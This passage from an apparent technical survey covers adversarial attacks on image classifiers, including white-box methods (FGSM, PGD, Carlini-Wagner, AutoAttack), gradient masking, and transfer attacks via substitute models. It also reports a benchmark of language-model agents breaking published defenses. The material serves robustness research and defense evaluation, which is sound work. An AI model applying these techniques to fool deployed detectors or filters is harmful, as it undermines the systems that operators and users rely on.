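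Xiong and colleagues give the same attacker two different labels in one paper. They call it black-box in their threat model, because the victim's parameters may differ from the attacker's, and gray-box in their description of the experiments, because the attacker uses a local model as a substitute. Neither label is unreasonable, but a reader who saw only "black-box" would probably imagine an outsider. This attacker takes part in the training, or used to, and has a model that started from the same global weights as the victim's.

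"Black-box" is also used inconsistently. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* reserves it for transfer attacks, because a query gives the attacker direct information about the target. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum use it for attacks that query the model and put transfer attacks in a separate category. A black-box success rate may therefore come from an attacker who sent thousands of queries or none.

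### Who moves first

Fenaux and colleagues also use game theory to distinguish attackers. The defender chooses a model and the attacker chooses an attack. An attacker who can read or query the deployed model can respond to the defender's choice, so this is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower observes that choice before acting. A transfer attacker has no access to the target before delivering the adversarial example, so neither side can react to the other. The researchers treat this as a simultaneous game and look for its Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

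They used this framework to study whether a defender should disclose that a model has a defense, such as adversarial training. In their experiments with nine transfer attacks and 181 image classifiers, attacks usually worked better when the attacker's substitute model and the target were both defended or both undefended. Disclosing this choice lets the attacker match it, which turns the simultaneous game into a sequential one.

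For one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM, the target models' average error rates on ImageNet were:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender has to announce a choice, the attacker will pick the worse number in that column for the defender. The defender therefore chooses a defended model and accepts an error rate of 36.41%. If the choice stays secret, the defender can do slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model. Let $q$ be the probability of doing so. The attacker gains nothing from either substitute over the other when

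$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q),$$

which gives $q \approx 0.215$ and an expected error rate of 36.07%. Disclosure costs the defender 0.34 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the same attack gives the defender no reason to randomize, because a defended model is better against either substitute, so disclosure costs nothing.

Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure did not hurt the defender on CIFAR-10 and hurt it by 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, and that hiding whether a model has a defense helps the defender.

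Only the size of the effect is a finding, because the setup of the sequential game fixes its direction. The defender has to commit to one type of model, so disclosure could never have helped the defender. The effect is also small compared with the error rates, and most of the errors are unrelated to the attack. The defended ImageNet models misclassified 28.34% of images without any attack.

The loss comes from revealing which model the defender has deployed. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the defender could publish its policy for choosing a model, including the 21.5% probability, without losing anything, provided the outcome of each draw stayed secret. Following that policy would still be risky, because anyone who later obtained the weights could easily attack the undefended models. The experiments don't measure how much the defender would lose by disclosing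 more, such as which defense a model uses, and that could matter more than disclosing that a defense exists.

### Is a white-box attacker realistic?

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but say the main reason to study them is to test systems and defenses against worst-case adversaries. A white-box attacker can do anything a less informed attacker can, by ignoring the extra information. So if no perturbation within the budget fools a model, an attacker with less knowledge can't find one either. But a model that resists attackers who can't see inside it might still fail if an employee leaks the weights.

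Model weights are often not secret. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey for practitioners, says that usually only internal teams have white-box knowledge, but that open-source models are particularly exposed. Vassilev and colleagues note that organizations also build products by adapting pretrained models. If the original model is public, an attacker can start with a model closely related to the product's, even when the company keeps the final weights private. In ordinary federated learning, the server sends the weights to the participants.

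The best-known objection comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), which grew out of a 2022 research seminar that opened with a survey of machine-learning practitioners' views on security. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the researchers, who came from universities and industry, could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients to craft an attack.

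The objection is especially strong for network intrusion detection, where a model detects attacks in traffic data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't read such a model's gradients and that operators don't build these systems to answer outsiders' queries. The features also constrain one another, so an attacker can't, for example, change the number of packets in a connection without affecting its total size or duration. The paper uses this argument to support an alternative to more resource-intensive defenses, so its case is stronger if gradient attacks are impractical.

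Published examples of "real-world" attacks may not settle whether attackers would use such methods in practice. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined cases mostly from MITRE Atlas, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One problem it identifies is that academics carried out some of the attacks on production systems without malicious intent. Those cases show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone would want to use it.

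Attackers who compute gradients are probably rare, because easier methods often work, as with the simple edits in the phishing samples. The failure to find any is only weak evidence that none exist, because a successful adversarial example doesn't necessarily reveal how someone made it.

An attacker doesn't need gradients to make an adversarial example. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file, keeps the best one, and otherwise follows the same procedure as a gradient-based attack. The gradient shows which parts of the file are worth changing. Without it, the attacker has to search more blindly, but the model still has the same weakness.

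Some work on weaker attackers is unrealistic too. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that studies have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It finds that such attacks are less effective against commercial cloud services, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers evaluate them. Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic kind, since companies usually keep their model weights secret and can limit queries. But they assume the attacker can get the training data, which they say typically come from public sources. That assumption is plausible for a general image classifier, but much less so for one trained on a hospital's private scans.

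White-box tests are the right way to judge whether a defense works, because a defense that depends on the attacker's ignorance can fail once the attacker learns more. But they are poor evidence of how often attacks will happen or which attacks a particular operator should expect. An operator deciding how much accuracy or money to give up for a defense also needs evidence about likely attackers.

### Stating a threat model

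Researchers can avoid most of the confusion by listing what the attacker knows and can do. Meymani and Razavi-Far's evaluation is a good example because they specify most of these details. Their defense combines nine image classifiers, with a gate that sets the weight of each one.

| Item | Meymani and Razavi-Far's attacker |
|---|---|
| Stage and goal | Evasion; any wrong label |
| Architecture and parameters | Known |
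| Training | Procedure known |
| Defense | Known; the attacker computes gradients through all nine classifiers and the gate |
| Outputs | Full scores, without a query limit, since the attacker can run the model |
| Control over the input | Every pixel, within the range 0 to 1 |
| Budget | $L_\infty$; $\epsilon = 8/255$ for PGD, and 0.01 to 0.09 for a single-step attack |

We can describe the attacker in Xiong and colleagues' paper in the same form, without using the label black-box or gray-box. The attacker again wants any wrong label, with a budget of 8/255. They know the task and have their own data and local weights, but they don't have the victim's data or weights and don't need to query the victim's model.

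## Attacks with full access to the model

A white-box attacker uses gradients of the loss with respect to the input to search for adversarial examples. Computing each gradient takes one forward pass, which runs the input through the network, and one backward pass, which works back through the layers to find how each input value affects the loss. The number of gradients therefore measures how much computation an attack needs, regardless of the attacker's hardware.

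### FGSM: a single step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used to test the linear argument. It changes every input value by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y; w)\big).$$

Take the linear classifier with weights $w = (2, -1)$ again, now with the labels "positive" and "negative" for scores above and below zero. The input $x = (0.3, 0.2)$ has a score of $s = 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, and "positive" is the right label. The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ turns this score into a probability of about 0.60, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(s)$. Its gradient with respect to the input is

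$$\nabla_x \ell = -(1 - \sigma(s))\, w \approx -0.40 \times (2, -1) = (-0.80,\ 0.40).$$

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it lowers the first value and raises the second. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, the input becomes $(0.15, 0.35)$ and the score becomes $0.30 - 0.35 = -0.05$, which flips the label. The score falls by $3\epsilon$, so any $\epsilon$ above $0.4/3$, or about 0.133, is enough to flip it. No other perturbation within the same $L_\infty$ limit lowers a linear score further.

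A deep network has no such guarantee, because the gradient describes the slope only at $x$. The score may drop below zero halfway along the step and rise again before the end. FGSM tests only the end point, so it would miss the adversarial example in between.

FGSM computes only one gradient, but it can still change many of an undefended model's predictions. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a network that predicts, from a CT scan of a plastic test object, how confident a human observer would be that the scan shows a small, faint insert. FGSM changed the predicted confidence class for up to 75% of the images at intermediate perturbation budgets.

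### PGD: repeated steps within the budget

An attacker can improve on FGSM by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) describe how this approach developed in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM with a small step size. Madry and colleagues then added a random starting point, which gave projected gradient descent (PGD). Many researchers treat the two as the same attack.

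For an $L_\infty$ budget, PGD picks a random starting point $x^0$ within $\epsilon$ of the original and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x^t, y; w)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves a point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under $L_\infty$, the attacker only has to clip each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. Under $L_2$, the attacker scales any perturbation longer than $\epsilon$ down to length $\epsilon$, and usually steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign.

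On the two-feature classifier, with $\alpha = 0.06$ and a start at $x$ itself to keep the numbers simple, three steps go as follows:

| Step | Input before projection | Input after projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.30, 0.20) | 0.40 |
| 1 | (0.24, 0.26) | (0.24, 0.26) | 0.22 |
| 2 | (0.18, 0.32) | (0.18, 0.32) | 0.04 |
| 3 | (0.12, 0.38) | (0.15, 0.35) | −0.05 |

The third step would bring the total change in each value to 0.18, so the projection reduces it to 0.15. PGD ends at the same point as FGSM but computes three gradients instead of one. The extra gradients don't help here because the gradient is the same at every step. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so PGD can adjust its direction at each step.

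Restarting the search from several random points gives it more chances to find a successful perturbation. A search that follows the gradient can stop at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a better point exists elsewhere within the budget. It can also begin on a flat stretch with no useful slope, as happened to Biggio and colleagues' early attack on neural networks. An attack with $T$ steps and $R$ starts needs $T \times R$ gradients per image, so 100 steps from each of 10 starts need 1,000 gradients, compared with one for FGSM.

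The attacker still has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss. Poor choices make the attack fail more often, which makes the model appear more robust than it is. This is a serious problem when the person running the attack also invented the defense.

### Carlini-Wagner: the smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD both need a budget in advance. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In its $L_2$ form, which Balli and colleagues also used, it minimizes

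$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x + \delta), \qquad h(x') = \max\Big(Z_y(x') - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i(x'),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

$Z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, which is the network's raw score before conversion to a probability. The function $h$ is positive while the right class has the highest logit. Once a wrong class leads by $\kappa$, $h$ stops falling, and the attack can only reduce the size of the perturbation. A larger $\kappa$ makes the misclassification more confident but requires a larger perturbation.

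Szegedy and colleagues had already minimized a weighted sum of perturbation size and loss. The main improvement is to replace the ordinary loss with the difference between two logits, which keeps its slope even when the network is very confident. The ordinary loss becomes almost flat in that case, so its gradient nearly disappears.

The constant $c$ sets the weight of misclassification relative to perturbation size. In the two-feature classifier, let the positive class have logit $s$ and the negative class logit 0, with $\kappa = 0$. As long as the score stays positive, the minimum is at $\delta = -\tfrac{c}{2} w$, which lowers the score by $2.5c$. With $c = 0.1$, the score falls only to 0.15 and the attack fails. At $c = 0.16$, it reaches the boundary, with $\delta = (-0.16, 0.08)$ and an $L_2$ length of about 0.179. This perturbation is shorter than the FGSM one, which had a length of 0.212,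 but its largest single change is 0.16, which exceeds the $L_\infty$ budget of 0.15.

In a deep network nobody knows the right $c$ beforehand, so the attack tries several values and runs a full optimization for each. Nine values with 1,000 steps each take 9,000 gradients per image. DeepFool needs less computation. Morimoto and colleagues describe it as treating the boundary as flat near the current point, moving straight towards it, and repeating this until the label changes.

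A Carlini-Wagner attack gives a distance for each image, and a researcher can find the accuracy at any $L_2$ budget by counting the images whose distance exceeds it. These distances are upper limits, since the optimizer may have missed a closer adversarial example.

On the CT model, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on about 50% of images, fewer than FGSM at its best. This is odd because the attack has no fixed budget, and a large enough change should alter almost any prediction. The likely cause is how Balli and colleagues built the logits. The network outputs a single confidence number, which they had to convert into four artificial class scores, and this may have given the optimizer poor gradients. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust.

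### AutoAttack: a fixed set of attacks

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to take these choices away from the person running the evaluation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) quotes their description of it as a "parameter-free, computationally affordable, and user-independent ensemble of attacks". It runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

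1. **APGD-CE** is PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size, which shrinks when progress stalls.
2. **APGD-DLR** is the same search with a loss built from differences between logits. The loss divides one difference by another, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it. The standard version aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. **FAB** looks for a small perturbation that crosses the boundary, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does.
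4. **Square Attack** changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, demonstrates attacks on a defended model from 2019, using 50 CIFAR-10 images and perturbations of up to 8/255. The model classified 46 images correctly without an attack, 29 under a simple PGD attack and 27 under APGD-CE. APGD-DLR, run only on those 27, caused one more misclassification, which left a robust accuracy of 52%. The full test gives this model 59.53%, so 50 images are enough to compare attacks but too few to score a model.

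Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report a larger comparison on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and four defended models:

| Model | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
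| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

For the ResNet-101, 100 steps of PGD missed adversarial examples for 43 photographs, so PGD overstated robust accuracy by at least 4.3 points. It overstated the accuracy of the two most robust models by 1.6 points, which made the weakest model look closer to the others than it is. The AutoAttack figures may also be too high, because no number of failed attacks proves that an image has no adversarial example.

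AutoAttack requires a lot of computation. In the standard version, an image that the model still classifies correctly after every attack requires about 1,900 gradients, plus up to 5,000 forward passes for Square Attack. Tests that use less computation may do as well on many models. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* reports an attack that succeeded more often than AutoAttack on most of the robust models tested, with 1/38 of the forward passes and 1/16 of the backward passes on average.

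### Gradient masking

All of these attacks except Square Attack depend on useful gradients. A defense can make the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

Multiplying both weights by 1,000 is enough to do this to the two-feature classifier. Every score keeps its sign, so every prediction stays the same, and $(0.15, 0.35)$ still gets the wrong label. But the score of the original input is now 400, and the factor $1 - \sigma(400)$ in the gradient is about $10^{-174}$. The 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use can't represent anything that small, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. FGSM takes the sign of zero and returns the input unchanged. PGD does no better unless a random start lands near the boundary. An evaluation with either attack would probably count this input as robust.

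An attacker who notices the problem can use the gradient of the score instead of the loss. That gradient is $(2000, -1000)$, which points in the same direction as before. Defensive distillation, a defense from 2015, had a similar weakness. Its training method produced very large logits, so gradients of the ordinary loss vanished and earlier attacks mostly failed, but the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on logits, succeeded.

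Rounding masks gradients in another way. Suppose a defense rounds each feature to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before classifying. A small change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But the features of the adversarial example $(0.15, 0.35)$ are already multiples of 0.05, so rounding does not change it. Random defenses, such as resizing each image by a random amount, leave a gradient, but it applies to only one random draw and may point the wrong way for the next.

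Several symptoms suggest masking. Taking more steps should not make an attack weaker, so a model on which FGSM beats PGD is suspicious. Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks either, because a white-box attacker can see inside the model. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, screens models before the main evaluation, and one of its checks compares white-box with black-box results. Another check is to run an attack with a very large budget. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray. The classifier can't label them all correctly, so on ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. If an attack at that budget leaves accuracy at 40%, it has failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

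### How adapted attacks broke published defenses

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued against relying on masked gradients. They examined nine defenses described as secure against white-box attacks in papers just accepted by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, under the threat model set out in each defense's paper.

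Their attacks repaired the gradient in a way that suited each defense:

- For a step without a useful slope, such as rounding, the attacker runs the real defense in the forward pass but replaces that step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. In the rounding example, it is enough to pretend that the output of the rounding equals its input. The gradient is then the one from the undefended classifier.
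- For a random defense, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, $\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x \ell(t_i(x), y; w)$, where $t_i$ is the $i$-th random transformation. This multiplies the cost by $k$. With 30 draws, a 100-step attack needs 3,000 gradients.
- For a defense that runs a long optimization on the input, the attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through every step of that optimization.

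After 2018, more researchers tested their own defenses with adaptive attacks, but these tests often weren't enough. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from major conferences, most of whose inventors had tried to evaluate them adaptively, and got around them all. One defense, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the score changes abruptly as the input changes. The attackers estimated the overall slope from many nearby points. No single strategy worked against every defense, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

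In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They count thirteen for the 2020 paper and eight for the 2018 paper, whose own summary gives seven.

Standard tests have exposed some failed defenses without being adapted to them. The late-2020 edition of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists four proposed defenses with a robust accuracy below 2% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. All four had a clean accuracy of 89% or more, and two had appeared at major conferences. One had a robust accuracy of 0.00%, the same as a model with no defense.

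RobustBench handles the rest mostly by restricting which defenses it accepts. According to the rules as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a defense must generally have nonzero gradients with respect to the input, contain no randomness, and run no optimization loop when it classifies. These rules exclude the main forms of masking that defeated earlier evaluations. They also exclude some defenses that might work, and the maintainers acknowledge an exception for those with provable guarantees. The maintainers argue that adaptive evaluation takes a lot of time and is impossible to standardize, while a fixed test is accurate enough for models that follow the rules. They still accept results from adaptive evaluations that lower a model's score.

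Evaluations that use adaptive attacks can also be wrong. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported reducing the accuracy of a defense by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, which combines predictions from several image resolutions, to near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors* (2025) found that the attack's code had let perturbations grow far beyond the intended limit of 8/255 without the attackers noticing. One example reached about 83/255, ten times the limit. This removes the evidence that the defense had failed, but doesn't show that it works. Such errors are easy to detect by checking that the largest difference between the original and altered images does not exceed $\epsilon$. AutoAttack prints this difference at the end of each run.

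### AI agents as attackers

Carlini and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could break defenses against adversarial examples. An agent receives a defense's paper and code and has to produce adversarial images that get past the defense. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research code and 24 that two researchers had rewritten in clean, simple code as exercises for a self-study course.

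| Agent | Exercise versions | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the exercises (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 75% | 13% |
| Best on the real code | 54% | 21% |

Some of the defenses already had published attacks, which a model could have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this inflated the results much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't significantly improve its success rate. The main obstacle seems to have been the code, because both agents did far better on the exercises, which implement real defenses from the literature in readable code.

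These results date from March 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since then, so the success rates are best read as a minimum for current agents. Even a 21% success rate is evidence that adaptive attacks can be automated. However, a success on this benchmark does not definitively show that a defense is broken, because the researchers may have run some defenses with poor settings.

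### The most robust models today

The best entries on RobustBench for the two main $L_\infty$ tests are:

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with a method called MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The figures come from a copy of the documentation that Ecosyste.ms stored in August 2025, five months after the project's code last changed. They are probably still current. In April 2026, the official RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 had the same scores in third to sixth place, and in July, Bunzel (2026) noted in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

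On CIFAR-10, the best robust model misclassifies 6.3% of test images without an attack, and attacks within the budget add 20 points to that error. On ImageNet, attacks with half that budget lower the best robust model's accuracy by 19 points. Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow, since the best entry in late 2020 already reached 65.87% accuracy under attack. Robust models also remain less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. Bunzel reports 99.50% accuracy for the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet, although part of the gap is due to differences in architecture.

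Bunzel names different winners, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. Both use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the features of an already trained network. RobustBench's documentation lists the same two models at 73.10% and 58.92%. The scores probably differ because Bunzel used the AutoAttack results, while RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found. The leaderboard shows both numbers for another model, MixedNUTS, with 70.08% under AutoAttack and 69.71% under an adaptive version of it. If that is why the MeanSparse scores differ, AutoAttack overstated those models' robustness by 2 to 3 points, and the ranking changes when stronger attacks are included.

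Differences of that size can also come from the choice of test images. Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% for a Swin-L loaded from RobustBench, which lists 59.56% for what appears to be the same model. They used 1,000 images, while RobustBench's example command for ImageNet uses 5,000. With 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a one-point lead between two models tested on different samples is very weak evidence that one is better.

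## Attacks built on a substitute model

An attacker who can't read a model's weights can run a white-box attack on a different model and rely on the result transferring. The procedure has three steps:

1. Obtain or train a substitute model for the same task.
2. Compute an adversarial example for the substitute, using PGD or another white-box method.
3. Send that example to the target.

### Where the substitute comes from

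If the target model's developers used public training data, the attacker can download a substitute or train one on the same data. Fenaux and colleagues gathered 102 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections for their comparison of transfer attacks.

Other attackers have only data similar to the target's training data. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues tested this case on handwritten eights and nines. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each substitute on 5,900 others, without querying the target. When they trained the substitutes on a fifth as many images (1,180), attacks built on those with strong regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple, still caused similar error rates in the targets. But both sets of images came from the same collection, so the attacker's data matched the target's more closely than they might in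 practice.

The target doesn't need to have gradients. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has none, yet small perturbations computed on other models fooled it. One tree separated eights from nines by checking whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

An attacker with very little data can use the target itself to label more. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only labels and has about a hundred images. The attacker queries the target for the labels of these images and trains a first substitute $F$ on them. For each image $x$ that the target labeled $\tilde y$, the attacker then makes a new one,

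$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{\tilde y}(x)\big),$$

where $F_{\tilde y}$ is the substitute's output for that label and $\lambda$ is a step size, here 0.1. The attacker queries the target for the labels of the new images, adds them to the collection and retrains. The formula picks directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, where extra labels say most about the target's decision boundary. When the researchers queried the target with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn. Each round doubles the collection, so $n$ starting images require $n \times 2^6$ queries after six rounds.

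The researchers uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits to three commercial services, which trained classifiers automatically and kept the models hidden. They then attacked these classifiers with FGSM examples computed on their substitutes:

| Service | Starting images | Queries | Substitute | Examples misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 150 standard test digits | 9,600 | Neural network | 84.24% |
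| MetaMind | 100 digits the researchers wrote themselves | 6,400 | Neural network | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 100 standard test digits | 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% |
| Google | 100 standard test digits | 800 | Logistic regression | 88.94% |

These attacks used a large budget, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3. This is about 77 of the 255 brightness steps, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for color photographs. The digits remain readable, but the changes are easy to see. The classifiers also misclassified between 5% and 8% of digits without any attack. The results show that an attacker can build a useful substitute from a few hundred labels, but the same success rates would be unlikely with photographs and a small budget.

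A substitute can also get around gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.4. FGSM fooled it 43.29% of the time when they computed the gradient on the classifier itself, and 71.25% of the time when they used a substitute. The substitute worked better because its gradients weren't masked. When they trained with a budget of 0.3 and attacked with the same budget, both attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time.

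### Gradient alignment

The substitute trained on the researchers' own handwriting labeled only 67% of test digits correctly, compared with MetaMind's 94.97%. Most of its adversarial examples still transferred, because the attack uses the substitute's gradient rather than its predictions.

Demontis and colleagues worked out how much a transferred perturbation raises the target's loss. Let $\nabla_x \ell$ be the target's gradient with respect to the input and $\nabla_x \hat\ell$ the substitute's. For a small perturbation $\hat\delta$, the target's loss rises by about $\hat\delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell$. Under an $L_2$ budget, the attacker moves a distance $\epsilon$ along the substitute's gradient, so

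$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla_x \hat\ell \cdot \nabla_x \ell}{\|\nabla_x \hat\ell\|_2} = \epsilon\, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker uses the target's own gradient, so $\cos\theta = 1$. A transfer attacker gets a fraction $\cos\theta$ of that increase. The size of the target's gradient also matters, because a target whose loss changes slowly is harder to fool with any substitute. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the attacker uses only the signs of the substitute's gradient, which gives

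$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \hat\ell) \cdot \nabla_x \ell \le \epsilon\, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_1.$$

The two-feature classifier with weights $(2, -1)$ gives the input $(0.3, 0.2)$ a score of 0.4, and FGSM with a budget of 0.15 lowers the score to −0.05. Suppose the attacker has to use a substitute:

| Substitute's weights | Substitute's label for the original | Perturbation | Target's new score |
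|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, -2)$ | Negative (wrong) | $(-0.15,\ 0.15)$ | −0.05: the attack succeeds |
| $(2, 1)$ | Positive (right) | $(-0.15,\ -0.15)$ | 0.25: the attack fails |

The substitute with weights $(1, -2)$ mislabels the original input, but its weights have the same signs as the target's, so it yields the same perturbation as a white-box attack. The substitute with weights $(2, 1)$ labels the input correctly but has the wrong sign for the second feature. Lowering that feature raises the target's score by 0.15, which cancels half of the 0.30 reduction from changing the first feature.

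Under an $L_2$ budget, the size of each weight matters as well as its sign. The cosine between the target's weights and the substitute weights $(1, -2)$ is 0.8, and for $(2, 1)$ it is 0.6. A white-box attacker needs an $L_2$ budget of about 0.179 to reach the boundary. An attacker using either substitute can also reach it, but needs that budget divided by the cosine, which is about 0.224 for the first substitute and 0.298 for the second.

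The attack can work even if the substitute has some of the target's weight signs wrong. In the earlier example of a color image with 3,072 values and weights of size 0.01, a white-box perturbation within 8/255 moved the score by 0.96, more than the 0.5 needed to flip the label. If the substitute has the right sign for 80% of the weights, the 20% it gets wrong cancel the effect of another 20%, leaving 60% of the original shift. That is about 0.58, which still flips the label. In this example, the attack fails when fewer than about 76% of the signs agree.

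In the experiments by Demontis and colleagues, closer alignment had a statistically significant correlation with a smaller gap between transfer and white-box attacks. The formula is less reliable for large perturbations or strongly curved models because it approximates the loss as linear. An attacker also can't compute $\cos\theta$ without the target's gradient. The account still suggests how to choose a substitute. For evasion attacks, heavily regularized models transferred better than complex models trained by the same method. A complex model's loss can change a lot when its training data change, so an attack may get stuck at a point that is adversarial only for that model.

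An attacker who wants an adversarial example to transfer should also use the whole perturbation budget. The smallest perturbation that fools the substitute moves the input barely across the substitute's decision boundary, and the target's boundary might be slightly further away. The Carlini-Wagner attack therefore transfers better with a large confidence margin $\kappa$.

### Ensembles, momentum and random transformations

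Each gradient computed on a substitute combines a part that would also work on other models with a part specific to that substitute. The main methods for improving transfer take an average over many gradients, so that the shared part remains and the rest mostly cancels.

An ensemble averages over models. Adding the scores of the two substitutes above gives a classifier with weights $(3, -1)$. These weights have the same signs as the target's, so the attack succeeds, although one of the two substitutes fails alone. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, combined vision transformers with different patch sizes. The small-patch networks added finer details to the perturbation, and the large-patch networks preserved its overall structure.

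Momentum averages over the steps of the attack. The attacker replaces the gradient $g_r$ at step $r$ with a running average,

$$m_r = \beta\, m_{r-1} + (1 - \beta)\, g_r.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a gradient from ten steps earlier still has about 35% of the weight of the newest one. A direction that recurs therefore accumulates, while one that appears at only one point fades.

An attacker can average over versions of the image by randomly cropping, resizing or recoloring it at each step before computing the gradient. Li and colleagues used random crops covering 50% to 100% of the picture. When they matched whole images instead, the attack fit the substitute models best but transferred worst, a sign that it had overfitted to them.

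Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that one crop per step gives a very noisy direction. In vision transformers, gradients from two crops had a similarity below 0.1 even when the crops overlapped by 60%. A small shift changes which pixels fall into each patch, and this affects the calculation for the whole image. They therefore average $K$ crops at every step. If the crop-specific parts have total variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\bar\rho$, the variance of the averaged gradient is at most

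$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\, \bar\rho\, \sigma^2.$$

Ten uncorrelated crops reduce the variance to a tenth, but ten crops with a correlation of 0.5 can leave more than half of it. The same arithmetic applies to ensembles, so ten nearly identical substitute models may help less than three different ones.

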